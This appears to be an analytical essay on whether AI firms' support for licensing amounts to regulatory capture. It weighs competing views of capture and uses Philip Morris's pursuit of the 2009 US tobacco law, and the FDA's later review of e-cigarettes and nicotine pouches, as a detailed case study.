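But the public can rarely inspect the model and often has only the developer's word, so the developer's profit motive matters. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. If the company would issue a warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% when it is not, hearing the warning should raise the estimate to about 43%. If the company profits from fear and would issue the warning 90% of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 20%.

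A company's warning may be worthless as evidence if the company profits from it, but that does not make the danger less likely. Critics who conclude for that reason that the warning is false are lowering their estimate of the danger without justification. The sensible response is to look for evidence that does not come from the company, such as tests by outsiders. But Sacks says that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If he is right, someone else needs to check its findings.

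People's financial interests do not reliably predict what they say. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly. He would presumably profit if Anthropic belonged to one, so his warning deserves some extra weight, though he is a venture capitalist with other investments to consider.

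### Sincere backers can still shut others out

Much of the defence concerns motive. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, from a newsletter by saanyaojha, rejects the idea that Amodei warns of danger to protect his market position, and sees him as feeling obliged to describe what is coming. Even if that is right, fixed compliance costs would still weigh most on the smallest developers. The American Conservative accepts that Amodei may have benevolent intentions but objects to his proposals because it expects them to stop new companies from getting started.

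Sincere support for regulation may even make the problem harder to see. A laboratory that believes in its own safety methods will naturally recommend them as the legal standard, and its rivals will have to adopt them even if they have found a cheaper way to be safe.

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture counts only advantages that the industry deliberately brought about. They cite research showing that large firms can gain from regulation without capture. A start-up that cannot afford a licence is shut out of the market whether or not there was capture, so the test does not help with this problem.

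Capture is also very hard to prove under this test. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" because accusers must first settle what the public interest is. Engstrom (2013) notes that people can present virtually any policy as serving it. Carpenter and Moss's best candidate for proven capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, one of Stigler's examples, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. They admit that their standard may miss real cases, and accept this because they think false accusations are far more common.

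Legislators can avoid much of the argument about motive by comparing what different rules would cost firms of different sizes. Townhall contrasts audits, whose cost is fixed, with liability, which grows with the harm a product does. It complains that Amodei's essay asks for audits and never mentions liability, but the difference in cost exists whatever his reasons were. Liability also has a weakness. The threat of a lawsuit restrains a start-up with $5 million in the bank far less than a company with billions to lose, because the start-up cannot pay for a catastrophe.

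## The case that weak rules are the greater danger

A third group of writers thinks the worry about entry barriers is mostly misplaced. They argue that companies usually use their influence to get fewer, weaker or later rules. If they are right, a licence that the leading laboratories helped to write is more likely to be too lax than too strict.

### Corrosive capture

*Corrosive capture* is Carpenter's term for an industry using its influence to weaken or remove regulation that serves the public. In the taxi example, the cab owners would leave the number of permits alone and persuade the commission to drop brake inspections. Fares might fall, but more passengers would ride in cabs with faulty brakes.

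In *Corrosive Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) think pressure to reduce regulation is probably now considerably more common than pressure to expand it, and that entry barriers are most likely not industry's main goal. They acknowledge that the FDA looks like an obvious candidate for the older kind of capture. An industry with a global market approaching $1 trillion has good reason to turn the agency's power over drug approval against newcomers.

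They explain the change by the decline of agencies that govern a single industry and the growth of health, safety and environmental rules. Airlines could use the Civil Aeronautics Board to keep out competitors, but a furniture maker gains much less from a workplace safety rule that covers every factory in the country, and would usually prefer a rule that costs less to follow. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, goes further in a chapter of the same book, arguing that firms now mostly try to weaken regulation to save money, so the word "capture" has lost its meaning.

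This history is a poor guide to frontier AI in one respect, because a licensing agency for frontier models would govern one industry with a few leading firms and would control entry to it. Stigler wrote his theory for this older type of regulator. The record of large technology firms still supports the third group, since even Ball, who opposes such an agency, finds that these firms have often exploited existing regulation instead of seeking new barriers.

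The two kinds of capture call for different remedies. If lobbyists diluted the earlier rule, which had a net gain of $40 million a year, until it prevented $15 million of harm and cost $5 million, the public would lose $30 million a year. Repealing the diluted rule would lose the remaining $10 million as well. An agency that is beyond repair may need to be replaced, as the US Department of the Interior did with its offshore drilling regulator after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Moss and Carpenter also mention a proposal to have the White House office that reviews new regulations examine agencies' failures to act, since a captured agency may cause harm through inaction.

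### Accusations of capture as a lobbying tool

People who believe that regulation always serves the largest firms will naturally want less of it. Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars often take this step too quickly. Their example is a 2002 article in which the economist Simeon Djankov and others compared countries' rules on starting a business and concluded that strict ones brought no visible social benefits. Djankov and his World Bank colleagues then set up a programme that recommended deregulation to governments and tracked their progress. Carpenter and Moss object that the article allowed for only two kinds of regulation, good and captured, when most rules fall somewhere in between.

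Companies can also allege regulatory capture in their own interest. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture in AI, citing Andreessen and his firm among others. In 2023 the firm said it would donate to candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The paper also cites a 2021 article on Boston's taxi and ride-hailing trade which, judging by its title, argues that a "regulatory capture frame" legitimised deregulation there.

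### What 100 news articles contain

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to document corporate influence on AI rules. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, private meetings, retaliation against whistleblowers and "ethics washing" (posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action), and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

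The 100 articles came from two sources. Reuters published 75 of them during three periods that contained four policy events: the British AI summit and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act in the winter of 2023–24, the Seoul summit of 2024 and the Paris summit of early 2025. The researchers began with more than 24,000 search results, narrowed them to 181 relevant Reuters articles and sampled from those. They drew the other 25 at random from a collection that they had built up themselves, deliberately made up of articles about regulation and capture. (The news summary in TUN's *Study* describes all 100 as coverage of the four events, which is wrong.)

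The difference affects the totals. The researchers' own 25 articles yielded 79 instances of capture mechanisms, or about 3.2 each, while the Reuters articles averaged 2.3. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Eleven Reuters articles contained no capture mechanism.

Two people coded each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, overlapped on at least one for another 44, and chose none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. This is a normal way to handle difficult judgements, but the first round suggests that another team using the same list could reach a rather different total.

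The most useful finding for the third view is that none of the eleven recurring justifications Birhane and colleagues identified for industry's position is a request for stricter rules. They found at least one of the eleven in each of 49 articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). But the coders were looking for arguments that excused capture, so they might not have recorded a plea for licensing as one. The first period they studied also began in October 2023, five months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

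News reports show what journalists learned and thought worth printing. Reuters may never report a quiet meeting that changed a clause, but it will report a chief executive's speech against regulation, even if the speech persuades no legislator. The count also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AI companies behave worse than carmakers or banks. It covers mechanisms, whereas Carpenter and Moss's test requires an outcome, and a company can lobby, complain and exaggerate without changing policy. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They nevertheless urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than their data support.

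### What 17 interviews add

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with experts who see the policy process up close. Most were in the United States, and they included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and think-tank researchers.

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. They described several ways this could happen: binding laws with feeble requirements, exemptions for particular companies, duties placed on the businesses using a model rather than on its developer, and reliance on self-regulation. The channel of influence they named most often, in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13.

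Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and at least two of them played it down. One said developers were not yet seeking such barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason is weaker now, since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing share sales by October 2026. The other said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. A $2 million compliance programme is only 0.2% of that sum, but the argument doesn't apply to a developer that trains an open model for $2 million.

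The former congressional staffer's account was much closer to Salop and Scheffman's. According to the staffer, large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, which saves them further spending and forces competitors up to the same level.

The interviews record expert opinion in early 2024, when no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the interviewees were mostly predicting. Wei and colleagues did not choose them at random, and showed them a prepared table of influence channels, which probably affected which channels they mentioned. The researchers contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and their list of interviewees includes no start-up founder or investor. These omissions kept the leading laboratories from defending themselves, but also left out the people most likely to complain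 about entry barriers.

Most of the interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that it had. The interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest was, naming 14 different goals for regulation. Only preventing harm came up in more than seven interviews.

One of their examples shows how far the third view is from the first. An interviewee complained that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its computing threshold. Ng, who defends open-source AI, sees such an exemption as protecting small developers from large companies, while this interviewee saw it as a loophole that industry had lobbied for. Both can be right, because an exemption makes it easier for small developers to compete and also reduces protection for the public. Which effect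 matters more depends on how dangerous the exempted models are.

### A mild law to prevent a severe one

Tobacco looks like the critics' best case because the market leader lobbied for the law, and the third camp also cites it as evidence. Birhane and colleagues list preemption and "policy substitution" among the tobacco industry's methods. Policy substitution generally means offering a weaker measure in place of a stronger one.

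Suppose a company sees a 40% chance of a severe law that would cost it $5 billion, an expected cost of $2 billion. A mild law would cost it $1 billion for certain but cut the chance of the severe one to 10%, which lowers the total expected cost to $1.5 billion. The company would therefore support the mild law even if it had no competitors.

In 1892, Olney gave the railway president a similar reason for keeping the Interstate Commerce Commission, calling it "a sort of protection against hasty and crude legislation".

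A company with this motive would ask for lenient terms for everybody, and for a national law that stops states from going further, as AI companies have done in trying to override state laws. A company that wants to raise its rivals' costs would accept strict terms as long as the rivals found them harder to meet. Philip Morris's search for weak terms fits the first motive, but Myers says the company kept supporting the bill after its loopholes had closed, which is harder to explain this way. A dominant firm may also have both motives, and want a law that is mild overall but still harder on everyone else.

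### Where the three views disagree on facts

The three views imply different outcomes when a rule takes effect, so the history of tobacco, banking and drugs can count for or against each.

| Question | Rules serve as barriers | Support does not prove capture | Weak rules are the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the leading firms want the rule? | Yes, because of its effect on rivals | Perhaps, for reasons unrelated to rivals | Usually not, unless it prevented something stricter |
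| Did it cost rivals more? | Yes, by the leaders' design | Often, as a side effect | Perhaps, but a diluted rule costs everyone little |
| Did competition shrink because of it? | Yes | Only if other causes cannot explain the change | Probably not much |
| Did the public gain? | No, or much less than promised | Possibly, even if industry influenced the rule | Less than from a stronger rule |

A firm may oppose a bill for years and endorse it once it is sure to pass, so the answer to the first question can depend on the date. The third question is harder to answer because it involves causation. Small firms were disappearing from many industries before any new law, so a merger wave after a law does not prove that the law caused it.

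On the fourth, critics of licensing often compare a rule with no rule, while those who fear weak rules compare it with a stricter one. A law that prevents some deaths and costs little compares well with no law, but anyone who condemns it for being weaker than a stricter law has to show that Congress would otherwise have passed the stricter one.

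## Why Philip Morris asked for federal regulation

Philip Morris argued in court for more than three years that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes, then spent nine years asking Congress to grant that authority. Lawsuits against the tobacco industry forced millions of pages of internal documents into public archives, so researchers can compare what the company told Congress with what its executives told each other, which is seldom possible with a company that asks for regulation.

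### From the 1996 rule to the 2009 law

In August 1996 the FDA issued a rule meant to keep teenagers from smoking. It barred stores from selling cigarettes to anyone under 18, banned billboards near schools, and required advertisements in magazines with many young readers to use only black text on a white background. To claim authority over cigarettes, the agency classified nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices that deliver it. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued.

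The companies won because drug law would have forced the FDA to ban cigarettes if it had authority over them. The agency may let a drug or device onto the market only if it is safe and effective, and cigarettes are plainly unsafe. Yet Congress had passed several laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. On 21 March 2000 the Supreme Court therefore ruled, by five votes to four, that Congress had never meant the FDA to regulate tobacco, as *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Burrows, 2008) explains. The FDA could now regulate tobacco only if Congress passed a new law.

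The tobacco industry had already come close to accepting FDA regulation. In June 1997 the companies agreed with a group of state attorneys general to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept limited FDA authority, in return for protection from class-action lawsuits. The deal needed an act of Congress. Senator John McCain's version would have cost the companies $516 billion and given them less protection from lawsuits, so they spent $40 million on advertising against it, and it failed in June 1998. That November the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 states for about $206 billion. This Master Settlement Agreement restricted cigarette advertising but did not address FDA authority.

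*Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009), a critical study of the later bill, dates Philip Morris's change of position to February 2000, a few weeks before the ruling. The company was still asking the Supreme Court to stop the FDA from regulating cigarettes while an internal memo endorsed "sensible regulation". These positions are less contradictory than they look, because losing in court would have put cigarettes under a law written for medicines, whereas Congress could write rules for cigarettes alone. The company had also been preparing for some time. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, a later study of industry documents, describes a 1999 Philip Morris presentation that called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions about less harmful products.

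In 2001 Philip Morris backed two Republican bills, one by Representative Tom Davis and one by Senator Bill Frist. The leading health groups saw loopholes in them, and neither came to a vote. Senators Mike DeWine and Edward Kennedy introduced a compromise in May 2004 that both the company and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids welcomed. The Senate approved it 78 to 15 in July, but House negotiators removed it from a larger bill in October. Its sponsors tried again in 2005 without success. In July 2008 the House passed a similar bill 326 to 102, despite the Bush administration's opposition, but the Senate never took it up. Congress passed the bill on 12 June 2009, and it became law ten days later.

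### What the company's files show

The main study of Philip Morris's motives is McDaniel and Malone's *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005). In the summer of 2004 they searched the public archive of the company's papers for "FDA", "regulatory strategy" and "societal alignment", then used the results to find further search terms. They found over 18,000 documents. About 3,000 were relevant, most of them from 2000 and 2001.

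In 1999 Philip Morris drew up a plan called *Societal Alignment* to meet "society's expectations of us as a responsible manufacturer and marketer", especially of risky products. *Fortune* had ranked the company the second most admired American corporation in 1990 but 147th in 1997, and according to Barker its stock lost $83.2 billion in value in 1998 and 1999. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, the senior vice president for corporate affairs, told the board that federal regulation was part of the plan and would help Philip Morris end its isolation and be seen as a normal, legitimate company.

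A poll the company commissioned that month suggested he was right. Half of American adults had an unfavourable view of Philip Morris, but the figure fell to 35% when they knew it supported FDA regulation. That effect may not last once people hear other things about the company. Still, the company had few other ways to win over three in ten of its critics, and supporting regulation didn't require it to sell fewer cigarettes.

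In public, Philip Morris talked mostly about predictability. It had tested several explanations on 12 focus groups and found that people believed business reasons more readily than moral ones. An internal memo then listed stability, predictability and uniformity as core messages, along with keeping cigarettes for informed adults. A company that sells a dangerous product in fifty states probably does want predictable rules. But Philip Morris chose that message after learning that people would believe it, so its public statements are weaker evidence that it wanted predictability than the board speech is that it wanted a better image.

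Executives also thought regulation was coming anyway. They expected the Republican Congress of 2001 to write milder rules than any later Democratic one, so they decided to act at once. As in the earlier example, the company was accepting a mild law to make a severe one less likely.

*Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, another document study, attributes Philip Morris's change of tactics in the late 1990s to unprecedented legal losses as well as falling public opinion. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, quote a 1998 white paper by the company's lawyers on what "reasonable" FDA authority would look like. Under this proposal, adults would go on accepting the inherent risks of smoking, while the government would make sure that manufacturers added no further risks and would keep consumers informed. Glantz and colleagues read this as an attempt to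 move responsibility for warning smokers from the company to the state. Philip Morris also cited its support for regulation in its defence against the Justice Department's racketeering suit, as proof that it had changed.

Philip Morris tried to hide how closely it was involved. Parrish told the *Washington Post* in June 2001 that the company had "significant problems" with the Davis bill and did not back it, but its public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points, a letter seeking co-sponsors and an opinion article for Davis to use. The firm also scolded a company lawyer for admitting to a trade journal that Philip Morris preferred the two Republican bills.

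### What it asked for and what Congress enacted

In March 2001 Philip Morris published a white paper on the regulation it favoured, but the paper left out some demands that appear in the company's internal files. The table compares McDaniel and Malone's findings with the 2009 law.

| What Philip Morris wanted around 2001 | What the 2009 law provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation of cigarettes as cigarettes, not as medical devices | A separate chapter of food and drug law for tobacco | Won |
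| No standards that would make cigarettes taste unappealing or remove all nicotine | The FDA may not ban all cigarettes or cut nicotine to zero, but may order other changes | Partly won |
| Preserved preemption of state warning rules and some damages claims | States regain power over advertising but cannot set their own product standards | Partly won |
| Text-only warnings covering 25% of the pack | Warnings with pictures on the top half of the front and back | Lost |
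| No public-health test for reduced-risk products | Such products must benefit the population as a whole | Lost |
| Continued use of "light" and "ultra light" | No use of "light", "low" or "mild" from July 2010 | Lost |
| No new limits on marketing seen mainly by adults | The FDA may restrict advertising as far as the First Amendment allows | Lost |

Philip Morris lost on more provisions than it won, but the ones it won protected the product itself. Besides limiting the FDA's power over bans and nicotine, US Congress' *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control and Federal Retirement Reform* (2009) stopped the agency from requiring a prescription for tobacco or raising the minimum age above 18.

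The 2001 bills would also have forbidden product changes that made cigarettes "unacceptable for adult consumption". Health groups objected that a company could cite any fall in smoking as proof that its cigarettes had become unacceptable. Congress left this clause out in 2009, but required the FDA to consider whether a standard was technically achievable and whether it would create demand for contraband. Barker had warned about the contraband provision in the 2007 version of the bill. If the FDA ordered manufacturers to halve the nicotine in cigarettes, Philip Morris could argue in court that smokers would turn to the black market or smoke more to get the same dose. The company might not need to win, because years of appeals would discourage the agency from trying again. Glantz and colleagues expected the same kind of litigation under the final law.

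Philip Morris defended federal preemption of state law more fiercely than any of its other demands. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 stopped states from requiring their own warnings, and courts had read it as blocking certain damages claims by smokers. The company's white paper did not mention preemption. But when Frist's staff drafted a bill in 2000 that would have repealed the 1965 clause, John Scruggs, the chief lobbyist, told them that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill it. The 2009 law partly repealed the clause, letting states and cities restrict cigarette advertising again, but it kept the limits on damages claims, which mattered most to Scruggs. Congress also added a new preemption, barring states from setting standards for cigarettes themselves, except for fire safety. A company that sells the same brands nationwide could be content with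 that, although another provision did not affect pending lawsuits.

The test for reduced-risk products was a more serious loss. Under the company's proposal, the FDA would have asked whether a new cigarette was less harmful to the person smoking it. Under the law, the agency must also consider people who don't smoke and people who might otherwise quit. If a million smokers switched to a cigarette that was 20% less harmful, harm would fall by the equivalent of 200,000 smokers. But if another 300,000 people smoked it because they thought it was safe, when they would otherwise have quit or never started, they would add the equivalent of 240,000 smokers. The cigarette would then fail the test Congress adopted, even though it would have passed the company's.

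Cigarette companies have so far mostly avoided having to print pictures on their warnings. The FDA chose nine pictures in 2011, but cigarette companies sued, and a federal appeals court struck them down in 2012. The FDA issued a new set in 2020, but *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*, a study of smokers' opinions, reports that litigation was still delaying them in December 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Final Rule Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes*, the FDA also left the 1996 ban on billboards near schools out of its reissued marketing rule because the Supreme Court had struck down a similar ban in Massachusetts.

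Philip Morris continued to support federal regulation as the terms became less favorable to the company. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2008), the record of an October 2007 hearing, includes a statement in which chief executive Mike Szymanczyk accepted warnings on 30% of the front and back of the pack and broad FDA power over product standards. He later endorsed the bill that became law, with reservations about its limits on what a manufacturer could tell consumers.

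The wish for a better image explains this persistence fairly well, since Philip Morris could present itself as the company that asked for regulation whatever the size of the warnings. McDaniel and Malone suspected a more cynical motive in 2004. They thought Philip Morris had endorsed a strong bill, probably knowing that the House would kill it, and had then boasted of its partnership with the health groups until they told it to stop. Their guess doesn't fit well with the company's continued endorsement of the bill until it passed.

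Glantz and colleagues offer a better explanation for the 2009 law. Lawmakers had negotiated its basic terms years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to dominate Washington, and health advocates didn't reopen them after Democrats won the presidency in 2008. On this account, the company's strategy of seeking regulation early succeeded, though later than it had hoped. However, the Senate might not have passed anything stricter, since even the compromise took five years to pass.

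### Why smaller rivals fought the bill

R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, and Lorillard opposed the bill. Lorillard claimed to support "reasonable" federal regulation but said this bill would give its larger rivals a competitive advantage. Opponents outside the industry made a similar point. Alan Blum, a physician who directed a centre for the study of tobacco at the University of Alabama, suggested calling the bill the "Marlboro Protection Act", after Philip Morris's best-selling brand.

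The rivals complained mostly about advertising. Cigarette advertising can persuade people to smoke and persuade smokers to change brands. A smoker who sees no advertisements for a year will still think of Marlboro, but is much less likely to hear of a new brand or of a reason to try Camel. Limits on advertising therefore raise the cost of winning customers, and smaller firms need to win more of them. This tends to freeze market shares, which suits the company with the largest share.

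Glantz and colleagues, who disliked the law for other reasons, agreed that it would help Philip Morris. They wrote that even a law that was perfect for public health would do so, because it would tend to preserve the status quo.

Barker objected that less advertising would probably also mean fewer smokers, so Philip Morris could gain market share and still sell fewer packs. He added that the 1998 settlement had already closed most outlets for cigarette advertising and the First Amendment would stop the FDA from going much further, so the new limits might change little for anyone. He thought Philip Morris might be more confident than its rivals that it could cope with a regulator, or the rivals' fears might be unfounded. He concluded that the industry's disagreement "remains a mystery".

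I would put more weight on the cost of advertising. Congress found that cigarette manufacturers spent more than $13 billion on marketing in 2005. Much of what one company spends on keeping its customers only cancels out what its rivals spend on taking them, so a rule that restrains everyone can leave all of them with more profit on fewer sales. A partial precedent came in 1970, when health advocates worked with the tobacco companies to take cigarette advertising off television and radio. Glantz and colleagues point out that this also ended the free anti-smoking messages broadcasters had been obliged to carry, which had affected smokers more than the advertisements did, and that the companies moved their marketing elsewhere. But a gain the whole industry could share doesn't explain why Reynolds and Lorillard fought the later limit. The frozen market shares are still the best explanation for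 their opposition.

In his 2007 statement, Szymanczyk denied that the bill would favour any one company. He said that both new and established brands had gained market share since the 1998 settlement, despite its advertising restrictions. These gains show that advertising limits do not freeze a market completely, but Philip Morris's rivals might still have grown faster without them.

### Burdening rivals as a motive

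It matters a good deal to critics of AI licensing whether Philip Morris wanted the law because it would hurt its rivals. The files offer little evidence that it did. McDaniel and Malone describe plans to repair the company's image, improve its position in court and get moderate rules while they were available, but they report no plan to raise other manufacturers' costs.

Philip Morris thought of its rivals mainly as opponents who made it look good. It publicly called them obstructionists who wanted to preserve the status quo, while a company lawyer privately assured a member of Congress that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because then nobody could call the effort pro-tobacco. Their opposition therefore helped Philip Morris whether or not the bill gave it any market advantage.

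Barker comes closer to the critics' theory. He calls the bill an example of industry capture and says that stricter operating standards would make it hard for new companies to enter the market. But he bases this on Stigler's general claim about what industries want and cites no company document. He also concedes that the bill contains no "smoking gun".

Barker's evidence on reduced-risk cigarettes is better. Philip Morris had invested more in them than its competitors had, including a $350 million research centre, but few people believed tobacco companies' claims about safety. FDA approval would make those claims credible and let the company profit from its research. Barker quotes an observer who summarized the company's attitude as "Just tell us what the rules are, and I can beat my competition." This is an ordinary competitive motive. A company that expects to win under a rule because its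 product is better isn't trying to burden anyone, unless it also shapes the rule so that only its own product can pass. Congress adopted a population-wide test, which was not the one Philip Morris had asked for.

What is missing from the files is weaker evidence than the number of files suggests. McDaniel and Malone searched for "societal alignment" by name, so they were bound to find a good deal about the company's image, and a memo about market shares might have contained none of their search terms. Employees writing after 1998 also knew that courts had opened the company's files before and might do so again. The most serious gap is in 2003 and 2004, when senators and lobbyists negotiated the compromise that became the 2009 law, including the review requirements for new products that later burdened small manufacturers. At the time of the search, the archive held only 115 Philip Morris documents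 from 2003 and none from 2004.

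## What the 2009 tobacco law did to competitors

Under the 2009 law, a cigarette that American shops were selling on 15 February 2007 can stay on the market without review, as long as its maker doesn't change it. Any newer tobacco product needs the FDA's permission. The exemption covered many small brands as well as Marlboro, Camel and Newport.

### Three routes to market

FDA's *Tobacco Regulation Activities*, the agency's report to Congress for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, describes three ways to get a new product onto the market:

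- An exemption covers a minor change to an additive in a product that is already legal.
- A finding of *substantial equivalence* covers a product that matches an older one, or differs from it only in ways that raise no new questions of public health. The older product must have been on sale on 15 February 2007 or have passed the same comparison itself.
- A full premarket application covers everything else. The company must show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", taking into account smokers who might quit because of it and non-smokers who might start.

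A company mostly has to describe two products to show equivalence, but for a full application it has to predict how a whole population will behave, which may require studies of smokers.

Hardly any e-cigarettes were on sale in the United States in February 2007, so e-cigarette makers have almost nothing from that date to compare a new product with. The law at first covered only cigarettes, rolling tobacco and smokeless tobacco, and the FDA did not extend it to e-cigarettes until 2016. Until then, new companies could sell e-cigarettes without the FDA's permission. Juul launched in 2015 and led the market within about three years.

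From August 2016, new e-cigarettes needed FDA permission, but those already on sale could stay for the time being. In 2017 the FDA gave their makers until 2022 to apply. According to the 2021 successor to Redhead and Burrows, health groups including the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids sued the FDA for waiting so long, and a federal court moved the deadline to May 2020, then to September because of the pandemic. Small vaping companies lost almost two years of preparation because of a lawsuit by the groups that Yandle would call the Baptists.

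### Who pays for the reviews

Tobacco companies pay the whole cost of the FDA's tobacco centre through *user fees*. The total has been fixed at $712 million a year since 2019. The FDA first divides it among six classes of product, then divides each class's share among its manufacturers and importers. In 2021 cigarettes accounted for 85% of the total, or about $607 million.

A charge proportional to a firm's share of cigarette sales gives large firms no advantage. Under such a charge, a company with half the market would pay about $300 million a year, and one with a thousandth of it would pay about $600,000.

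E-cigarette makers pay no user fees, because Congress left e-cigarettes out of the six product classes that are charged and the FDA concluded that it could not legally add them. E-cigarettes still take up a sizeable part of the FDA tobacco centre's work, so cigarette companies, Philip Morris above all, are paying the FDA to review products that compete with their own. A dominant firm designing a law to burden newcomers would be unlikely to choose this arrangement.

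### What an application costs

The application is a fixed cost, which burdens small firms much more than large ones. In 2016 the FDA estimated that a full application would cost between $28,566 and $2,595,224 per e-cigarette. The average was $466,563 for an e-cigarette and $131,643 for a bottled nicotine liquid. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy (2019), an independent office that represents small firms, quoted these figures in a letter objecting to the FDA's proposed rules on applications.

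The FDA later estimated the cost of applications by bundle, since a company can use the same studies for similar products. *Premarket Tobacco Product Applications and Recordkeeping Requirements*, the FDA's 2021 analysis of the final rules, estimates that a bundle costs $836,022 for e-cigarettes and $1,208,666 for e-liquids. An e-cigarette bundle contains about three products on average, and an e-liquid bundle about nine.

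The same analysis uses census figures to compare the cost for firms of different sizes. Tobacco manufacturers with fewer than 20 employees, which make up 60% of the total, have an average revenue of $3.09 million, and one e-cigarette bundle would cost 27% of that. For manufacturers with more than 500 employees, whose revenue averages $5.25 billion, it would cost 0.016%.

Small companies told the Office of Advocacy that most e-cigarette makers sell hundreds of products. One business had already closed three of its 14 stores and laid off 15 people in anticipation of the rules. The office contrasted these small companies with Reynolds, which had just filed an application of more than 150,000 pages after years of work by over 100 people. But Reynolds's page count is a poor measure of what the FDA needs, because a rich company can choose to send more. The FDA complained that applicants often submit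 large amounts of raw data that it doesn't require.

The Office of Advocacy's best objection was that the FDA attributed the cost of applications to its 2016 decision, even though it had said in 2016 that it could not predict the cost of rules it had not yet written. The FDA had relied on that attribution in 2019 to certify that its new rules would not significantly affect many small firms. The FDA replied that it had already said in 2016 that it expected the extension to drive many firms out of the market. In its 2021 analysis, it predicted "significant market consolidation" and concluded that most of the firms left to bear the cost of the new rules would not be small.

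The timing also hurt newcomers. The FDA published guidance in 2019 but did not issue final rules on what an application must contain until after the September 2020 deadline. By the end of 2019, it had turned away seven of the 18 application bundles it had received because they lacked basic information. A company with a regulatory department can handle such trial and error more easily than a vape shop can.

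### Applications, refusals and permissions

The FDA's model for its 2021 analysis implied about 62 bundles of applications between 2020 and 2022, covering roughly 400 products. By June 2021, more than 550 companies had submitted applications for 6.5 million products.

One reason is that each combination of flavour, strength and bottle size counts as a separate product. A company with 50 flavours, six strengths and four bottle sizes has 1,200 products to submit. Another reason is probably that the FDA generally let a product stay on sale for up to a year if its maker had applied on time, so even a poor application was worth filing. The FDA had assumed in its model that companies would apply only if they expected their profits to exceed the cost of eventually completing the application.

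The table shows the outcomes of applications in fiscal year 2025 only. The figures count products, so a single company can account for thousands of refusals.

| Product | Route | Authorised | Refused | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Exemption or equivalence | 47 | 653 | 660 |
| Cigars | Exemption or equivalence | 86 | 33 | 2,381 |
| E-cigarettes | Full application | 5 | 187,071 | 145,566 |
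| Other products, including nicotine pouches | Full application | 20 | 0 | 2,699 |

The FDA also refused 652 exemption requests from cigarette makers that year. Such a refusal leaves the existing version of the cigarette on sale, but an e-cigarette maker that is refused may have no legal product left.

By August 2026 the FDA had authorised 48 e-cigarette products, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Three Juul2 Products* (2026). Most belong to Juul Labs or to brands owned by cigarette companies, namely Vuse (Reynolds), NJOY (Altria) and Logic (Japan Tobacco). NJOY was independent when it received its first authorisations in 2022, and Altria bought it in 2023. An authorisation can help a small firm by making it worth buying, but the purchase leaves the market with one fewer independent competitor.

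FDA authorisations of nicotine pouches, which users place under the lip, are even more concentrated. Of the first 30 pouches authorised, 20 were ZYN products from Swedish Match, now part of Philip Morris International, which is separate from Philip Morris in the United States. The other ten came from Altria's subsidiary Helix, including four flavoured pouches reported in ConsumerAffairs' *FDA authorizes four flavored nicotine pouches amid youth-use concerns*. The FDA authorised eleven more ZYN products in August 2026. It has also let the company advertise the original 20 as carrying a lower risk of several diseases than cigarettes, according to Daily Tribune's *US FDA grants reduced-risk marketing claim to 20 ZYN nicotine pouches* (2026). Those 20 products passed the population-wide test that Philip Morris had opposed in 2001.

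Small companies have challenged FDA refusals in court with mixed results. Two makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids argued that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied by demanding strong evidence that their products helped smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, finding that the FDA's earlier guidance had not committed it to a lower standard. It sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to decide whether the FDA's failure to read the companies' marketing plans had made any difference.

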